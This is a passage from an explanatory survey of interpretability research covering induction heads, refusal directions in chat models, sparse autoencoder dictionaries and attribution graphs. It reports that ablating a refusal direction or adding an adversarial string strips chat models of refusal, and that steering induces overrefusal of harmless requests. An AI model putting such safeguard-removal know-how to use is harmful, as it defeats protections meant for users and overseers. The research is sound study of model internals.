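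Copying also has a second route. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. When they removed 32 of the token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased instead. Llama 3 8B, asked to repeat a short Python loop, rewrote it more compactly. Removing the meaning-copying heads made models worse at translating and producing synonyms but left their ability to copy random tokens intact. The separation was clear in three of the four models tested. Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the strongest heads of each type, whereas Olsson and colleagues had suggested that translation was a looser kind of induction performed by the same heads. However, some of the meaning-copying heads in one model had started out copying tokens.

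In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within a space of only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head takes to form grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The result is unusually complete, but it concerns a minimal task and a modified architecture.

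### How one direction came to stand for refusal

The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Harmful requests differ in subject, length and wording, and averaging over 128 of them shrinks this unrelated variation by a factor of about 11, the square root of 128. Subtracting the two averages then leaves mainly what consistently separates the two groups.

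The difference between the averages may reflect more than refusal. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so comparing the averages can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. The difference may also reflect topics or phrases that are more common in one group.

Arditi and colleagues therefore tested what the direction does in 13 chat models from five families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply lowered refusal rates, so the models depend on something along this direction to refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests as well. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is good evidence that the direction can cause refusal even when a request is harmless.

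They also began to explain where the direction comes from. In the smallest model, they identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to it. These heads normally attend to the user's request. When the researchers added a meaningless string known to prevent refusal, the heads attended to the string instead, and the direction nearly disappeared from the activations. This links the direction to a plausible mechanism, but the analysis covers only one string in one model and doesn't explain how the heads detect a harmful request.

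Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof because it shows that such a direction exists but doesn't establish that their method is the best way to find it. They also warn that the result might not apply to larger or proprietary models.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, defined a refusal direction by its effects instead of by averages. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make refusal less likely without changing answers to harmless requests. They used an optimiser to search for vectors that met these conditions.

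The search found directions with fewer side effects than the difference of means. Removing the difference of means from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference of means therefore probably captures something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They took several perpendicular directions, b₁ to b_N, and required every mixture of them to control refusal too, as long as no direction entered with a negative amount:

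r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λ_N b_N, where every λ is 0 or more

They call such a region a concept cone. With two perpendicular directions, it is a quarter of a plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cones with up to five dimensions in all of them. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, and sooner in small models.

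A cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the activation's score along the other unchanged at that point, but may change it in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and removed it while the model processed 128 harmful requests. In later layers, the activations then pointed less strongly along the difference of means. Removing the difference of means instead had the same effect on the perpendicular direction.

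They therefore proposed a stricter test based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions have *representational independence* if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to satisfy this condition and found several that came close and still affected refusal, although each additional one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together affected refusal more than removing one, which would be surprising if they were all aspects of a single mechanism.

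This is fairly good evidence that refusal has several causes, but we can't tell from it how many. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which may have made them more alike than the model's own mechanisms are. An optimiser can also find a direction that affects behaviour even though the model seldom uses it. They did show that text in a prompt can change activations along one of the independent directions, but they used an optimiser to find that text too.

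### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as those that are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person with a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of refusal, including these. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference of means in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

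In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions for two different kinds was typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees). Recomputing the direction for one kind from a fresh set of requests gave a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, so sampling doesn't explain the differences between kinds. The directions for different kinds are still much more alike than random ones, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with this many dimensions.

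The researchers then steered the models along each direction. They chose 200 requests so that, without steering, each model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, so it is more informative that the researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths. One exception was Qwen 7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left both rates close to 50%.

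The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's limitations, while three of the six safety directions produced refusals that all cited harm or ethics. The effect was weaker in other models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the corresponding direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

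A simple example shows how different directions can act like one control. Suppose each has a part in common with the others and a part of its own:

- direction for harmful requests: (0.71, 0.71, 0)
- direction for impossible requests: (0.71, 0, 0.71)

The first number is the part the two directions share, which makes the model refuse, and the other two numbers affect the wording. The cosine similarity between the directions is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Steering along either direction adds the same amount of the shared part, so both raise the refusal rate equally.

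Ablation, which removes a direction, works differently from steering. If an activation lies exactly along the direction for impossible requests, removing the direction for harmful ones leaves about (0.35, −0.35, 0.71), which still has half of the common part. In this picture, ablation would show that the two directions aren't interchangeable, even though steering would make them look that way.

The ablation results partly fit this picture. The paper reports that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left about 30 to 50% of refusals for incomplete, unanswerable, impossible and "person" requests. But on a common set of harmful requests, removing the same direction changed only about 2% of Gemma's refusals and 14% of Llama's. These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals, or with the large effects Arditi and colleagues found. The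 evidence for a shared control is therefore stronger for inducing refusal than for preventing it.

### What a feature dictionary adds

The same researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the common part in Gemma and Llama. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the dictionary's entries by a separation score:

separation = share of refused harmful requests on which the entry is active − share of answered harmless requests on which it is active

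An entry that is active on 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.8. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring entries for each kind of refusal and compared the lists. A few entries recurred across many kinds of refusal, including entries for harmful requests and prohibited content. A larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles, such as a terse "I don't understand" or a legal disclaimer.

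To test the entries, the researchers averaged the ten directions in each list and steered the models along the average. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests increased again, and entries chosen at random had much weaker effects. A weighted sum of the selected entries also came close to reproducing each difference-of-means direction, with similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

The dictionary gives a reason why the directions are partly alike, which the averages alone could not. But it describes the model at only one token position, just before the answer begins, so it may miss earlier steps such as recognising harm. Its labels also depend on the data. Several core entries were labelled as related to harm with one set of requests and to the model's abilities with another. The steering results were also uneven. When steered with the ten entries for crime-related refusals, Llama refused 98%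 of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones. Entries that separate refused requests from answered ones can evidently cause refusal without helping the model choose what to refuse.

### The sentence, the vector and the recipe

The claim that "one direction largely controls refusal" still works as a prediction about interventions. A researcher who adds a suitable direction to a chat model can expect it to refuse more. But the claim is wrong, or at least too simple, as a description of how refusal works, because several directions affect refusal, some of them independently. The claim about induction heads also holds only in part. It describes how models copy repeated text and explains much of the improvement in loss over a long passage, but it doesn't explain most few-shot learning in models of any size in use today.

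The vector is much less durable. It has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in the 14B version, so nobody could copy it from one to the other even if both models represented refusal in the same way. It can carry over between closely related models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which directions from chat models also worked in the base models, which had no chat training. But the vector isn't unique even within one model, where an optimiser can find others that work as well. The equivalent for induction is a list of particular heads, such as the ninth head in the third layer, which researchers have to draw up again for every model.

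The experimental method is the part of each finding that has lasted best. Researchers have used a difference of means to find refusal directions in models released after the original work, and to separate 11 kinds of refusal from one another. Laboratories now also use it to find directions for other traits, called persona vectors. Almost every paper that corrected the account of induction heads identified the heads with some version of the original test on repeated random tokens.

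A recipe can also mislead because it always returns a result. Two averages almost always differ, and in any model some attention head has the highest induction score. In *Reading Without a Reader*, all eight models had a head with a very high score, but in several of them removing that head made little measurable difference. Each new use of a recipe therefore needs its own ablation or steering experiment before anyone relies on the result.

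The main benefit of keeping these findings short was that other researchers could check them easily. Each finding implies a definite prediction about a small part of a model, which an academic group can test on open models with a few hundred prompts. The corrections have also been fairly short, so a researcher can still remember both findings in their corrected form. For induction heads, the correction is that other heads contribute most when a model learns a task from examples. For refusal, it is that different kinds of refusal have different directions with a common part.

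The short versions of the two findings mostly obscured how much the name of each behaviour covered. "In-context learning" covered both a falling loss and the ability to pick up a new task, and "refusal" covered recognising harm, lacking an ability and failing to understand the question. The mechanisms were real, but each explained only part of the behaviour named. The short versions also left out doubts about the evidence. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for large models "preliminary and indirect", yet three years later Yin and Steinhardt wrote that researchers widely considered induction heads the main driver of in-context learning.

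## How feature dictionaries are built and whether their entries are real

To build a feature dictionary, researchers collect activations from ordinary text and train a sparse autoencoder on them. They find out what its entries respond to only afterwards, whereas the work on refusal and induction started from a behaviour that researchers wanted to explain. There is no known set of correct features to check the dictionary's entries against.

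### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder calculates how active each entry is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

strength of an entry = encoder weights × activation + bias, or 0 if this is negative

reconstruction = offset + the sum of each entry's strength × its direction

Take the activation (3, 4), a dictionary of three entries and an offset of zero:

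| Entry | Encoder weights | Bias | Result for (3, 4) | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only entry 3 is active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 4.9 and gets (2.94, 3.92), which is close to the original.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make a loss as small as possible. For directions of length 1, the loss that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet is

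loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × the sum of the strengths

where λ sets the price of activity. With λ at 0.2, the example has an error of 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01 and a penalty of 0.98, for a total of 0.99. Entries 1 and 2 could have rebuilt the activation perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 1.40. The penalty is what makes the problem solvable. Infinitely many combinations of three entries add up to (3, 4), and the autoencoder can choose between them only by assuming that most entries are inactive.

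The penalty also makes the strengths too small. At a strength of 5, entry 3 would rebuild the activation exactly, but the loss would be 1.00, so training settles on 4.9, where the loss is slightly lower. Newer designs avoid this by setting separately which entries are active and how strong they are. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring entries on each token. BatchTopK fixes the total across many tokens instead, so a complicated token can have more active entries than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each entry and penalizes the number of active entries instead of their strength.

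None of these designs guarantees that the entries match the features the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Many researchers therefore call the entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the model uses.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a simple autoencoder partly because more powerful algorithms might extract features that are present in the activations but that the model itself can't access. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can probably access whatever features the encoder can.

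### From one layer to whole families of models

Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. They concluded that a typical entry was interpretable, but they didn't know whether the method would work on a large model.

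Within a year, two companies had shown that feature dictionaries could be built for large models. Anthropic published the Sonnet dictionaries in May 2024. The following month, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a dictionary of 16 million entries that OpenAI had trained using GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens. Larger dictionaries tended to have a higher share of inactive entries, from about 2% in the smallest Sonnet dictionary to 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues changed the training procedure and had few inactive entries even at 16 million.

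Since then, companies have mostly released more dictionaries instead of longer ones. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, which covers two of its open Gemma 2 models. It contained over 400 autoencoders, according to *Making LLMs Explainable*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its tools total more than 1 trillion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the largest model they describe. Producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The longest dictionaries for a single layer have about 1 million entries.

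*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 entries each. Adding up the listed layers and sizes gives 544 dictionaries with about 37 million entries in total, slightly more than the largest Sonnet dictionary has for a single layer. The interpretability company Goodfire has worked on a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It collected activations from 3 billion tokens, and these took up about 33 terabytes, according to its *interpretability infra at frontier scale*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces turn-averaged autoencoders, which describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. None of the sizes these developers have published for a single dictionary exceeds the 34 million entries of the 2024 Sonnet dictionary.

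Even the dictionary with 34 million entries is far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries, and correspondingly more training data. Counting individual entries may exaggerate how much is missing, because several general entries can together identify something specific. For instance, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City, although someone searching the labels for the city's name would not find it.

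### How entries get their labels

Language models write the labels because there are millions of entries, too many for any team to label by reading the texts. For each entry, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active and ask a language model to briefly describe what the passages have in common. In this one-shot labelling, the model gets one set of passages and, unlike newer AI agents, can't run experiments to refine its answer.

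Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 to label single neurons. They scored each label by asking a model to predict, from the label alone, how active the neuron would be on each token, then comparing the predictions with the real values. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the approach to autoencoders and developed five scoring methods that need less compute.

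A common way to test a label now is to give a model the label and a mixture of passages, and ask which ones activate the entry. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used up to 15 passages to write each label and 100 to test it, 50 that activated the entry and 50 random ones. Guessing would score 0.50, and the labels for one ordinary dictionary averaged 0.90.

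That score is a poor guide to how well a label would work as a search term, because half of the test passages activate the entry and hardly any ordinary text does. If an entry is active in one passage in 1,000, and a model using its label is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive passages, then out of a million passages the model would correctly pick 900 and wrongly pick 99,900. Fewer than 1% of its picks would be right. Most random passages are probably easier to rule out than this example assumes, but a test with 50 of them can't measure a small error rate.

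Checking labels also costs far more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling 540 entries for about $5 and scoring the labels for $45. At those prices, the 12 million working entries in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $110,000 to label and $1 million to check.

A label can be wrong because the entry is active on text that doesn't fit it, or inactive on text that does. Templeton and colleagues found the second error hard to test for, since the test requires an unbiased collection of passages about a concept. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge entry is active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

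Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, found that ordinary labels can be vague and inconsistent, which makes a catalogue hard to search. Their labels, written in a structured language, were as accurate but shorter and more consistent. Some entries can be understood only from their effect on the model's output, so Paulo and colleagues also score labels by changing an entry's strength and checking whether the label fits the effect. This method explains some entries that the other methods miss.

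### Evidence that a model uses its entries

A label can fit the text perfectly even if the model never uses the entry, so researchers also test entries by steering.

One Sonnet entry passes this test well. It responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responds to division by zero and other programming errors. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to be strongly active on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message, though the code had no error. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have had without the bug.

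Another entry is active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Activating it on a function that multiplies led Sonnet to output 3 as the result for the inputs 1 and 2, when the right answer was 2.

It's hard to see how these entries could have such specific effects if the autoencoder had merely found patterns in the text. But they are selected examples, and nobody has tested millions of entries this carefully.

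Another test of the entries is whether they improve on the model's neurons, which are available without training a dictionary. In a sample of entries from the smallest Sonnet dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen entries were also more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that dictionary entries have only a small advantage over the MLP's own components. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, a related method that imitates an MLP's computation, and concludes that many of the entries they learn essentially reproduce existing neurons.

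### Splitting and absorption

Entries change when researchers make the dictionary larger. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one entry for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has 11 narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting a general entry into specific ones is harmless if the specific entries only add detail. A person can use the ideas of "vehicle" and "bicycle" without deciding which one is real. But because of splitting, the number of entries doesn't measure how many features the model has, so eleven entries for San Francisco don't show that Sonnet has 11 San Francisco features.

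Absorption is worse because it makes labels false. Suppose a model represents "California" and "San Francisco" in perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1 whenever a text mentions the city. Two separate entries would have a total strength of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions would rebuild the activation just as well with a strength of only 1.41 (the square root of 2). Training therefore tends to move the California part into the San Francisco entry. The California entry then does not activate on text about San Francisco, although it still activates on text about the rest of the state.

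The usual tests easily miss this because the passages that activate the California entry are all about California, and few of the random passages are about San Francisco. But anyone who used the entry to find every mention of the state would miss passages about San Francisco.

Matryoshka training reduces absorption. It requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations by itself, then a longer part, and so on up to the full length. The short part has no room for a San Francisco entry, so its California entry has to respond to the city too. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites absorption as a reason for using a version of this method.

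### Dictionaries that disagree

If a dictionary listed the model's basic features, a longer one should add only features the shorter one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this in two ways.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports two experiments. In the first, adding some entries from a longer dictionary to a shorter one improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, so the shorter dictionary had been incomplete. In the second, a new autoencoder trained on the directions in a dictionary often split them into simpler parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Long dictionaries contain compounds like this, so there seems to be no length at which a dictionary is both complete and made of indivisible parts.

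Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random values. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, showed that the scale of the data also affects what an autoencoder learns. If one direction in the data is stretched by a factor of 100, an error along it counts 10,000 times as much in the squared loss, so the autoencoder concentrates on that direction.

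Xiao and Wilson used artificial data with known features and measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each feature and its best match. Undoing the stretch raised recovery from 0.506 to 0.913 without changing the information in the data. But when they generated the features on the stretched scale, undoing the stretch lowered recovery from 0.836 to 0.482. The best scale is the one on which the features were generated, which nobody knows for a real language model.

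Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary length that suits the task, or looking for basic units by other methods. Bricken and colleagues had left open whether models are really composed of features, but they found similar entries in different models, which suggests that entries aren't only accidents of training. I think this is a reasonable defence of individual entries that keep turning up, but it doesn't establish that a catalogue is an inventory, because the contents of an inventory shouldn't depend on who compiles it.

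### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the standard tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They began with artificial activations, each consisting of 100 numbers and mixing about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary length and number of active entries.

When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, even though it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs, including Matryoshka, recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the designs missed the rare features. All four still explained about 71% of the variation, so a dictionary can rebuild activations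 fairly well without recovering most of the real features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so there they compared ordinary dictionaries with versions in which some parts stayed random. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 entries, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | Variation explained | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one entry | Editing score |
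|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions entirely random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights entirely random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test checks whether one fact can be changed without changing others. For example, it transfers some entries' strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to see whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the local language.

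The dictionary whose directions stayed close to random also had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They point out that when a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, almost any concept will match a few of them by chance.

Training still shaped the near-random dictionary. Its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started, enough for an entry to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Its encoder could also learn freely when each entry should be active, which is all that label scores measure. When the encoder weights were random, only about 30% of entries had label scores above 0.7. But the directions' freedom to move doesn't fully explain the editing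 score, which fell only to 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues limited the movement to about 18 degrees.

Across two models and three layers, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variation than the random versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. In one later layer, every BatchTopK version had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict against autoencoders, which seems right to me. The results don't undermine the evidence for the code-error entry, but they mean that a good average score is weak evidence for the millions of entries nobody has examined.

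*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises the same problem by showing that dictionaries for untrained transformers got label scores similar to those for trained ones. This is probably because text has a lot of structure of its own. Even an untrained network gives the word "bridge" a different activation from "river", so an autoencoder can find an entry for bridges in a model that has learned nothing about them. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet are good evidence that an entry reflects something the model learned, because an untrained model has no knowledge of programming errors for an entry to control.

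### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can also test a whole dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with the 16-million-entry dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Reconstruction errors of similar size can harm a model's predictions by different amounts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that dictionaries missed a similar share of the variation in the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. But errors in the residual stream harmed the model's predictions most, perhaps because later layers depend on it for everything computed so far. They trained some dictionaries further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.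 They also note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of dictionary quality.

A researcher who only wants to read or steer a few entries can avoid most of this damage by adding the missing part back to the reconstruction. The model then behaves normally except for the intended change. This works well for studying one behaviour, but it doesn't help with enumerative safety, because whatever is in the missing part has no entry to check.

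### Reading a catalogue without a question

Someone who browses a catalogue with no particular question can still learn what kinds of distinctions a model makes. Entries with similar directions tend to have related meanings, so Templeton and colleagues could map them. Near an entry for inner conflict, they found one group about balancing trade-offs, another about opposing principles and legal conflict, and a third about reluctance and guilt. A researcher who is browsing might also come across something like the addition entry and decide to test it.

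A catalogue doesn't show which entries matter for a given behaviour, and the model may have a concept that the catalogue lacks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says sparse autoencoders have taught its researchers a great deal, but that such tools "don't speak for themselves".

The same catalogue is much easier to use with a specific question. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and investigated why it favoured "sad" over "happy". They ranked the active entries by how much removing each one changed that preference. The top entry responds when someone needs time alone, and the next responds to sadness and grief, which suggests that Sonnet had understood the remark and begun to infer an emotion from it. Ranking the entries by how strongly they were active was less helpful. Excluding some entries that responded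 to the start of the text, the one about needing time alone still came first, but the next two responded to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone".

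## What attribution graphs show and what they cost to read

Ranking a catalogue's active features by their effect on one answer shows which features matter but not how they affect one another. An attribution graph is a diagram that adds these connections. It shows which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced one output token for one prompt. Anthropic introduced the current method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

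### Building a graph

Sparse autoencoders describe activations but not the computation between them. A typical autoencoder feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that tracing features through all of them can produce intractably large circuits. As an alternative, they explored transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output from a few active features, so researchers can trace those features instead of individual neurons.

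Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph because similar features often pass a signal from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

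The researchers then replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, keep its attention heads, and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of fairly hard test prompts.

To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have effects but no explanation. The researchers also hold the attention patterns (how much each token attends to the others) at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

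With these parts fixed, the direct effects between features are linear:

effect of A on B = activity of A × weight from A to B

Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has four inputs:

- a "Texas" feature: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0
- a "say a capital" feature: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2
- a "Houston" feature: 1 × −0.5 = −0.5
- an error node: 0.3

They add up to 3.0, which is the feature's activity if it exceeds the feature's threshold.

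A ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features in Haiku, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of connections. They prune the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output along every path. The inputs above add up to 4.0 if their signs are ignored, so "Texas" supplies half of the total input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", the influence of "Texas" by this route is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If "Texas" also supplies 10% directly, its total influence is 40%.

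By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of all influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Their figures for one prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym, show what pruning costs:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
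| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that the remaining features explain, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. Many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Researchers simplify the graph further by grouping features by hand into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter mattered, so the researchers treated the three as one. Choosing the groups takes judgement, because the right grouping depends on the mechanism someone wants to describe.

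### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this from a memorised link between the two cities or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

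They checked this by changing the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku no longer answered with a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

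The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. The effects on other features are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their experiments confirm a direct connection almost automatically, because they keep attention fixed and the effect is linear. Effects further downstream and on the answer itself are more informative. The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, and they usually reported the layer where an intervention had the largest effect.

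Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give sizes for nearly the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B, whose transcoder has about 2.5 million features:

| Version of the graph | Features | Groups | Completeness | Influence from prompt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pruning | 1,182 | none | not given | not given |
| Grouped automatically | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 53% |
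| Grouped by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 30% |

The last column gives the share of influence that passes through the grouped features all the way from the prompt to the answer. The five-group version is easy to remember, but it leaves out 70% of the influence.

### Hours of reading for one token

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even in these they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, which they don't quantify. A trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. In a public summary, Anthropic says this work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

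If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying graph requires four to eight hours of work. Each graph explains only one output token. Reading one graph per token for a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or about three to six months of full-time work. That is at least 15 times as long as reading the labels of the active dictionary entries for the same answer at one layer.

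Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. Developers only need to train a transcoder once per model, and others can then reuse it. In May 2025, Anthropic released open tools for making the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method on small open models.

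At these success rates, a graph that shows nothing alarming is weak evidence of safety. Lindsey and colleagues say it should lower someone's estimate of the danger only modestly, because there is a significant chance the method missed a problem.

### What the graphs leave out

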